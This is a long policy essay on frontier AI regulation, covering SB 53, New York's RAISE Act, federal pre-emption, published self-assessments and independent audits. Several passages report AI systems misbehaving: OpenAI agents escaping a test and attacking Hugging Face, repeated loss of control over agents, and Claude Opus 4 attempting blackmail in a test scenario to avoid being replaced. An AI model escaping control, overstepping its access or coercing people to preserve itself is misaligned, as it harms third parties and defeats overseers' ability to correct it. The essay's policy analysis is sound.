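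A computing threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The threshold is also simple to apply for anyone who has the training records. Outsiders don't have them, so in practice the public learns from the companies which models are covered.

SB 53 includes a process for updating its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims conflict because outsiders can test a released model's abilities but can't measure the computing power used to train it. A lower threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, would cover more models but still miss the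 capable ones trained with the least computing power. Combining a computing threshold with one based on measured abilities would probably work better, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 seems to have done more to make existing frameworks binding than to prompt new ones. METR counted nine American companies that had already published a framework by December 2025. The law creates no public register of the companies it covers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a smaller developer without a framework is breaking the law.

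The first alleged breach came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the monitoring group that had criticised companies over their Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), the company argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that its tests had not found in this one, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode replied that OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan.

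In this dispute, an unclear sentence in a company's voluntary document became a possible legal violation, which gives companies a reason to write more carefully. But the company could also use the sentence's ambiguity as a defence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law set a low minimum requirement, which was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

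In a much more serious case that July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The attack exposed a gap in SB 53, which defines four categories of critical safety incident. Two of them, stolen or altered weights and loss of control, count only if someone is hurt or killed, and a third requires that a catastrophic risk has actually caused harm. On the known facts, the attack fits none of these three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could dispute how nearly every term in that definition applies to the attack.

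OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The Attorney General opened a formal investigation the same month. The California Attorney General's Office dates its subpoena of OpenAI to 29 September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its internal policies and, by its own admission, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state brought its two claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the internal policies are part of OpenAI's published framework, the same conduct could also violate SB 53, which requires developers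 to manage the risks of internal use.

The older laws let the state ask for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 provides only fines for breaking a framework. The state is seeking smaller fines under the older laws, $2,500 per violation for each defendant according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but there may be many violations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

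The public can't judge how well incident reporting works, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries without names, starting in January 2027. Even a complete summary would leave out most cases in which a developer lost control of a model but nobody got hurt, though regulators could learn from those cases before a disaster.

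### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the condition that it be changed, objecting that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version, which closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

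New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's law does. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments brought the law closer to California's by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cutting the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that breaks its framework twice could therefore owe New York $4 million and California $2 million, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

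New York's RAISE Act gives rule-making authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may be able to settle what a vague duty requires without waiting for the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The effect will depend on how strict the office is and whether it can hire people who understand frontier models.

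### From trusting developers to setting state standards

SB 53 took its general approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed that bill, led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The report recommends a policy of "trust but verify". Developers know their systems best, so the state should let them explain what they do, but it should also be able to check whether their explanations are true.

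The experts thought outside evaluation was particularly important because developers don't always volunteer information about their security and testing. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they also wanted lawmakers to consider evaluations of a model's risks and how widely people use it, rather than classify models by size alone.

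The legislature followed the first half of this advice more closely than the second. SB 53 penalises false statements and protects employees who report serious dangers, though its AI-specific protection covers only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the evidence behind a framework or a release report. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any.

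Newsom ordered a review in September 2026, after the escaped agents had alarmed the public. He announced the results on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The review's main recommendation was that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. In the earlier example, the state could require every developer to use two outside teams, and no company could reduce that number by publishing a justification.

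The other recommendations fill several of the gaps in SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them:

- developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident;
- whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees;
- developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI;
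- developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a large system in an emergency;
- the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to act.

A shutdown order would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. These limits matter because a shutdown could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, and a mistaken order would be very expensive.

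In 2025, experts recommended that someone verify what developers report about their safety practices. The new recommendations would complete that part of the advice and also stop developers from deciding for themselves how safe is safe enough. The events of 2026 support that change, since a company can now report its risks honestly, follow a weak framework and still lose control of its agents without breaking SB 53.

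State standards would also require somebody to choose the thresholds, a problem that SB 53 avoided. Licensed private verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, so they would make the real decisions if a standard were vague. Newsom had already sped up two new laws, SB 813 on such verifiers and AB 1405 on AI auditors. The state could postpone the hardest choices by starting with basic security rules, on which experts largely agree.

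Legislators would still need to settle which companies and models the standards cover. The governor's office describes standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News reports that they would apply to major developers of advanced models. If legislators kept the 10²⁶ threshold, even strict state standards would miss many capable models.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and any they pass will probably go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. He has supported public funding for computing but might not want everything that Newsom's experts proposed.

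### Federal law and the states

Congress could pre-empt, or override, much of this state law. The case for doing so is strongest for frontier models. A developer sells the same model in all fifty states, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, even though voters in other states have no say in them. Complying with conflicting rules would also take developers time and money without necessarily making anyone safer. Testing for weapons risks often involves secret information, which federal agencies can handle better than state offices.

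In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Congress rejected it that July. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's objection to "50 discordant State" standards. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the agencies have to persuade a court to block the statute, or Congress has to pass a law overriding it. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, so developers don't have to report twice.

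Bonta opposes giving Congress exclusive authority because it has repeatedly failed to agree on data protection and AI laws. The 2025 expert report was less absolute. In a passage quoted by Government Technology, the experts wanted states to leave room for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection". By that standard, a federal law as strong as SB 53 could reasonably replace it. Neither a ban on state laws with nothing in their place nor the White House accord of September 2026, which no law enforces, would qualify.

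The complaint about inconsistent state laws is fairly weak for frontier models, at least for now. New York rewrote its Act to match California's, so a developer can probably use largely the same framework in both states. The complaint would be stronger if California set its own technical standards while New York still relied on companies' own frameworks, especially if a third state then chose different tests.

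But that is a reason to have a good national standard, not to have none. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal legislation to set a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary from December 2026. A federal minimum at the level of SB 53 would leave California free to adopt the November recommendations. If Congress chose the same level but barred stricter state laws, developers across the country would go on writing their own safety requirements.

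## Published self-assessments and why trust depends on them

In a self-assessment, a company goes through a standard and shows which of its requirements it meets. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but neither document has to do this. Customers and the public depend on self-assessments because they can observe so little themselves. A yearly Stanford University review, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), found that developers most often offer notable models through online interfaces and rarely share the training code. A hospital can test how such a model answers medical questions, but it can't check who inside the company can copy the weights.

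### One row per requirement

A self-assessment is usually a table with one row for each requirement. Each row lists the status (met, partly met, not met or not applicable), the evidence, any exceptions, the date the answer was correct and the officer responsible for it.

Take the earlier draft requirement on model weights, with its copy-resistant software, exceptions approved by two people and yearly attempt at theft by an outside team. Two invented companies might fill in the row like this:

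| Field | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Met | Partly met |
| Evidence | "We use industry-leading security and test it regularly" | An outside firm, which the company names, tried to steal the weights from 3 to 28 August 2026, with access to designs and code, and failed |
| Exceptions | None that are material | 14 researchers used the weights without the copy-resistant software from 8 to 19 June; two named managers approved this |
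| Date | Under continuous review | Correct on 30 September 2026 |
| Responsible officer | The security team | The chief security officer, by name |

Company A's row may be true, but it would be very hard to prove false. If a former employee reported seeing the weights on an ordinary laptop, the company could reply that this exception wasn't material, or that it had since fixed the problem. Company B has published enough detail for several people to contradict it. The testing firm knows whether the August test took place and how it ended. A fifteenth researcher who used the weights directly in June would know that the company's count is wrong. A journalist who hears from the firm or the researcher can compare their account with a dated statement by a named person.

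Even so, a false version of Company B's row could go uncorrected for years if everyone who knew the truth kept quiet. Naming an officer makes this a little less likely, because that person has a reason to ask questions before signing. American law has applied the same idea to accounting since 2002, when Congress required the chief executives of listed companies to personally certify their financial reports.

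Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments, recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part. They particularly want to know whether a company changed anything because of its promise. A column for changes since the promise would show this, but few companies now volunteer the information.

### Why good companies should want to publish

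According to an old economic argument, companies will publish this kind of information even if no law requires it. Suppose three developers have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers prefer safer models but can't see the scores.

1. If all three stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, which is 60. The developer with 90 loses by this, so it publishes its score.
2. Buyers now know that the two silent developers have 60 and 30, and assume 45 for each. The developer with 60 can do better than that, so it publishes too.
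3. Only one developer is still silent, and buyers can work out that its score is 30. It gains nothing by hiding it.

Economists call this unravelling. The standard references are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

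The argument holds only if buyers can check claims, companies can publish at no cost, and readers notice when a company publishes nothing. AI developers and their customers often meet none of these conditions.

If nobody can check the scores, the developer whose true score is 30 can also publish a 90. Once buyers realise this, they ignore all the scores and go back to assuming 60 for everyone. The developer whose true score is 90 then gains nothing from reporting honestly and has less reason to keep spending money on safety.

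Publishing can also hurt a developer, because it takes staff time, may reveal secrets to competitors and can give lawyers material for a lawsuit. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing 20 points in buyers' eyes. The best developer still publishes, since 90 minus 20 leaves it with 70, more than the 60 buyers would assume if it stayed silent. The middle one would be left with 40, less than the 45 buyers assume if it stays silent, so it publishes nothing and buyers can't tell it from the worst. If the harm rose to 35 points, even the best developer would stay silent.

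Finally, buyers may not notice when a company has published nothing. If they keep assuming a score of 60 for any such company, the worst developer gains 30 points by not publishing.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news in a laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and the other had to act on whatever they learned. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others weren't suspicious enough when they heard nothing, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players predicted the others' reactions fairly accurately, and they hid more when they expected the others to be more trusting.

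A player who learns after each round what the other was hiding can become more sceptical. Someone who buys an AI model has few chances to learn this way, because they seldom find out what the developer left out of its report unless there is a scandal. A large customer with its own security team would probably do better than the players in the experiment, but most people who use AI don't have such a team.

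Even the best companies don't always publish. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary system of restaurant hygiene grades, found that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to display their grade, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants used theirs to stand out. The likely explanation is that an excellent restaurant with a strong reputation shows confidence by not displaying its grade. A famous AI developer might withhold its self-assessment for the same reason, and readers would then have no simple rule for interpreting its absence.

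### What hygiene grades did in Los Angeles

Restaurants also provide the best-known evidence that publishing information changes how businesses behave. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television channel broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited the restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

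Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A had about 5% more revenue than those with a B. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, and that diners switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall.

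Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Restaurants there received the same card from the inspector but could choose whether to display it. Hygiene improved almost as much in these cities, which suggests that companies will publish a grade voluntarily once it comes in a standard format. But Jin and Leslie point out that the restaurants may have expected the rule to reach them soon.

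The fall in illness made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Ho and colleagues had themselves relied on the finding when designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but it no longer held when they collected more data.

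The original study used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series shows that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling by the time grading began. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, it produced nearly the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

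In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. Admissions did fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but they conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, for instance if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens at once. That doesn't explain why admissions began to fall years before the rule, so the 20% figure is no longer good evidence for publishing grades.

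Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and revenue. But the illness figures were the main reason to believe that kitchens had become cleaner and inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, notes that Ho's earlier work found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The evidence that customers respond to a simple grade posted where they will see it remains fairly solid. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the rest, and that a prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get another.

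Inspectors graded these restaurants, which only displayed the results, so the studies support publishing an outsider's verdict more than publishing a self-assessment. The grade was also a single letter that anyone passing by could understand, while most AI safety reports are long documents that few customers will open.

### Reports under the G7's Hiroshima code

The largest international scheme for AI self-assessment comes from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a standard form for companies to report how they follow the code. The OECD publishes their answers.

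According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and must report at least every 12 months. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that the OECD lists participants but does not endorse or certify them. Each report is therefore the organisation's own account, although an organisation that knowingly submitted false answers would break a written assurance.

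The OECD initially published 19 reports from the first round, and the total eventually reached 25. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged to take part. Because many questions were open-ended, one company could describe a detailed procedure where another described its values. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university publication, relays recommendations for later rounds, including more structured guidance and tools for filtering reports by sector or size. Another recommendation is for reports to be clearer about auditing, so that readers can tell what a company has done from what it intends to do, which is unclear in Company A's answer in the example above.

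The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has a simpler structure and covers AI agents. Model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI now get different questions, which should make it easier to compare organisations with the same role. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form, according to OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Meta were not on the list, though they can still report because the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

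Doubling the number of participants is an achievement, but it does little to inform the public about the most dangerous models, which only a handful of companies develop. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports to be considered in its next review. The review appears not to have come out by early December, so it is too early to judge whether the new form has made the answers more comparable.

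### The STAR registry for cloud services

Cloud computing has a longer record with public self-assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, opened its Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR) registry for cloud providers in 2011. Anyone can read the entries for free.

At Level 1, a provider fills in a standard questionnaire about its own security. Version 4, from 2021, had 261 questions on topics such as encryption, staff access and incident handling. The provider answers yes, no or not applicable, and can explain how it meets each requirement. It also states whether the provider, the customer or both are responsible for the requirement, so that neither assumes the other is handling it. At Level 2, an outside auditor examines the provider.

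Providers have a commercial reason to take part. A bank or hospital normally sends its own security questionnaire before using a cloud service, and a provider with a thousand customers might receive hundreds of them, all slightly different. One public set of answers can replace much of that work and save the provider money, which removes one of the main obstacles in the economic argument. Customers' security teams also read the published answers, because they would otherwise have to ask the same questions.

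The weakness of Level 1 is that a provider can answer "yes" to every question with very little explanation. A customer may drop a more cautious provider from its shortlist for answering "no" to three questions, without reading why. The registry works best when customers write the answers into their contracts, because they can then sue over false ones.

In 2025 the alliance extended the registry to AI. STAR for AI uses a list of 243 controls, which cover the subjects in the cloud questionnaire and add model security. Level 1 is again a self-assessment, while Level 2 builds on certification under ISO/IEC 42001. STAR for AI suits a company that sells an AI service to businesses and wants to show that it manages data and access properly. But neither its controls nor ISO/IEC 42001 limit how dangerous a model may be.

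### What developers put in their system cards

Frontier developers publish most of their safety information in system cards, which are similar to model cards but longer. A system card describes a model together with its safeguards, and normally comes out on the day of release. It may report how well the model can find security flaws, whether it helped testers plan a biological attack, how often it deceived them, and what the developer did in response. The length of these documents varies widely. The model card that Google was slow to publish for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published a month later, had about 120.

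System cards often contain real evidence, including results that embarrass the developer, and unlike a safety framework, each one covers a specific model. But they have no common template. If a self-assessment has a row for model-weight security and the company leaves it blank, any reader can see the gap, whereas if a system card omits the subject, only a specialist is likely to notice. This makes it easier for developers to benefit from silence that readers don't notice, as the players in the laboratory game did.

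Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, looked at what 13 developers disclose about their leading models, in these cards and elsewhere:

| What the developer published | Number of the 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its ability tests | 2 |
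| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

The difference between the top two rows is not surprising, because test results on abilities help to sell a model, while results on risks can help someone sue the developer. The last row gives readers less reason to trust the results that companies do publish, because a model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

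The cards can also omit basic facts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for information about the model, such as its size and architecture. A developer may have good commercial reasons for withholding these details, but Wan and colleagues conclude that the usual documents are inadequate.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index behind these figures has scored developers since 2023. It awards one point for each of 100 items of information, from training data sources to whistleblower protections. Two researchers score each item separately, and the company can then challenge the result. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports on the 100 items, and the research team wrote the other six from public documents.

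| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Researchers |
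| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Researchers |

The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. Stanford's wider AI Index still used these scores in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. No newer edition of the transparency index appears to have come out.

The 17-point fall overstates the decline, partly because the list of companies changed. The nine companies that appear in both years fell by only 6 points, from an average of 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The questions also became harder. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. For example, a developer could once earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

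Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

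Companies' reporting didn't follow the economic argument, which predicts that those with something good to show will report, leaving silence as a sign of the worst. Anthropic didn't write a report, yet it scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did. Microsoft declined to take part and got no score, while Amazon took part and got a mediocre one. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little benefit in reaching the top. All five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ended up in the middle.

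Of the four companies that mainly sell to businesses, three took the top three places and Amazon came sixth. This fits the STAR registry's experience, because business customers ask questions before they buy. IBM got every available point for disclosing how it built its model, which shows that secrecy is largely a choice. But IBM probably had fewer valuable secrets to lose, because its model, built for an estimated $10 million, was much smaller than frontier models.

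A model can score high without being safe, because a company can earn a point for disclosing something bad and, in some cases, for explaining that another company holds the information. IBM scored 95, so outsiders can learn a great deal about its model, but they still have to judge the model themselves.

### Objections to publishing, and some remedies

Critics often object that self-assessments turn into box-ticking, where a company fills in the form well but changes nothing in the laboratory. This is a real danger when a form allows answers like Company A's. A shared template that requires dates, numbers and exceptions makes empty answers easier to spot, and it also seems to lead companies to disclose more. When the index team began asking companies for reports on a fixed list of questions in 2024, the companies published previously unreleased information on an average of 16.6 items each.

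A template doesn't help with companies that refuse to fill it in. For example, the EU has an official form for the training-data summaries that its AI Act requires. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five published summaries and found that four met the requirement, including some by small open-source teams. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got top marks throughout, while the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summary in the required form. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, which probably explains much of the delay.

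A second worry is that detailed reports help thieves and spies. This is a serious concern for network diagrams or the questions in a biological weapons test, but most useful rows contain neither. Company B in the example gave the dates of its test and the number of exceptions, which would hardly help anyone break in. Eight of the 13 developers in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect their weights. They include Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information on security grounds. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level weakens security little, if at all.

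When details really are sensitive, a company can publish a redacted version and give the full one to a regulator. The EU's code of practice works roughly like this. SB 53 also allows redactions, but requires the developer to explain what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. These rules are necessary because a company can easily mistake an embarrassing fact for a dangerous one. They still depend on an official having the time and knowledge to compare the two versions.

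The hardest problem is that honest companies may suffer for their honesty. A buyer who compares the two rows on weight security sees that Company A has "met" the requirement and Company B has only "partly met" it, and may well choose Company A. Anthropic had a similar experience in May 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that, in an invented scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The disclosure produced alarming headlines around the world, while developers that hadn't published such a test had nothing to explain. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to run such tests, or at least not to publish the results.

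Companies would risk less by reporting problems if the law protected those that did so in good faith. American aviation has used a version of this protection since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can normally avoid a fine or suspension. Regulators give up some penalties but learn about mistakes that nobody would otherwise have reported.

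Even partial protection could help. In the earlier example, a developer lost 20 points by publishing. The one with a score of 60 stayed silent because publishing would have left it with 40, while buyers assumed 45 if it said nothing. If protection halved that loss, it would be left with 50 and would publish. Buyers could then identify the worst developer again, provided they could trust the scores.

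Admitting a problem should not protect a company from all responsibility for it. If Company B promptly reports its 14 exceptions, the state might agree not to fine it for them, but should still require it to close the gap and should not protect it if someone used the gap to steal the weights. Otherwise a developer could gain immunity for any risk by reporting it. A company that left the exceptions out, or that reported 14 when it knew of 40, should get no protection. Somebody has to check the access records to tell these companies apart.

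## Independent checks on what companies report

An outsider who examines a company's safety report can ask three separate questions about it:

- Truth: is what the company reports correct?
- Compliance: did the company do what its own safety framework promised?
- Adequacy: is the framework good enough to keep the danger acceptably low?

A company can report truthfully, comply with its own safety framework, and still be dangerous. If the framework requires only an easy test of whether the company's AI can help someone make biological weapons, an auditor could honestly confirm that the company ran the test and published the right score.

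Checking whether a reported claim is true requires narrower access than the other checks. To check Company B's row on model-weight security, an auditor needs the testing firm's report, the log of who used the weights, and perhaps an hour with the two managers who approved the exceptions. To check a published test score, the auditor needs the exact version of the model, the questions and the raw answers.

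An auditor checking compliance has to look more widely, because a framework covers decisions across the whole company. This means reading release decisions and incident reports, and interviewing staff from several departments. The auditor also has to choose what to examine, because a company that picks the sample can offer only the model on which everyone followed the rules.

Outsiders can spot some inadequate frameworks from the published text alone, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored twelve frameworks. But to find out whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, auditors have to test the model with the safeguards on and off, which takes specialists in fields such as biology and hacking. They also need a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which even full access can't provide.

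The White House accord's external auditors would mostly answer the question of compliance, and California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside check at all.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who took measurements in three seasons and reported to the state regulator.

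Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. This happened even though the rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

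Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of these plants, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
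- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

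The remaining plants kept the old system, and the colleges checked some of them near the end for comparison. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the colleges' checks found 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

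The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on improvements. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to about 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

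Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers unless auditors were assigned at random.

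The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Gujarat's regulator could also penalize a plant that got a bad report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits of AI developers would probably have less effect if nobody acted on them.

Pollution is also easier to measure than AI risk. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one is careless or lying. Back-checks would work nearly as well for many questions of truth and compliance, such as how many people used a model's weights directly in June. But two honest teams could easily disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate.

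### Credit ratings before 2008

Judging a framework's adequacy is like rating a bond. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies such as Moody's, which were paid by the issuers they rated, gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, and later downgraded large numbers of them. An agency could please a client by making a slightly optimistic assumption about house prices, without falsifying any measurement.

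Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study randomly assigned raters, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it supports the same conclusion.

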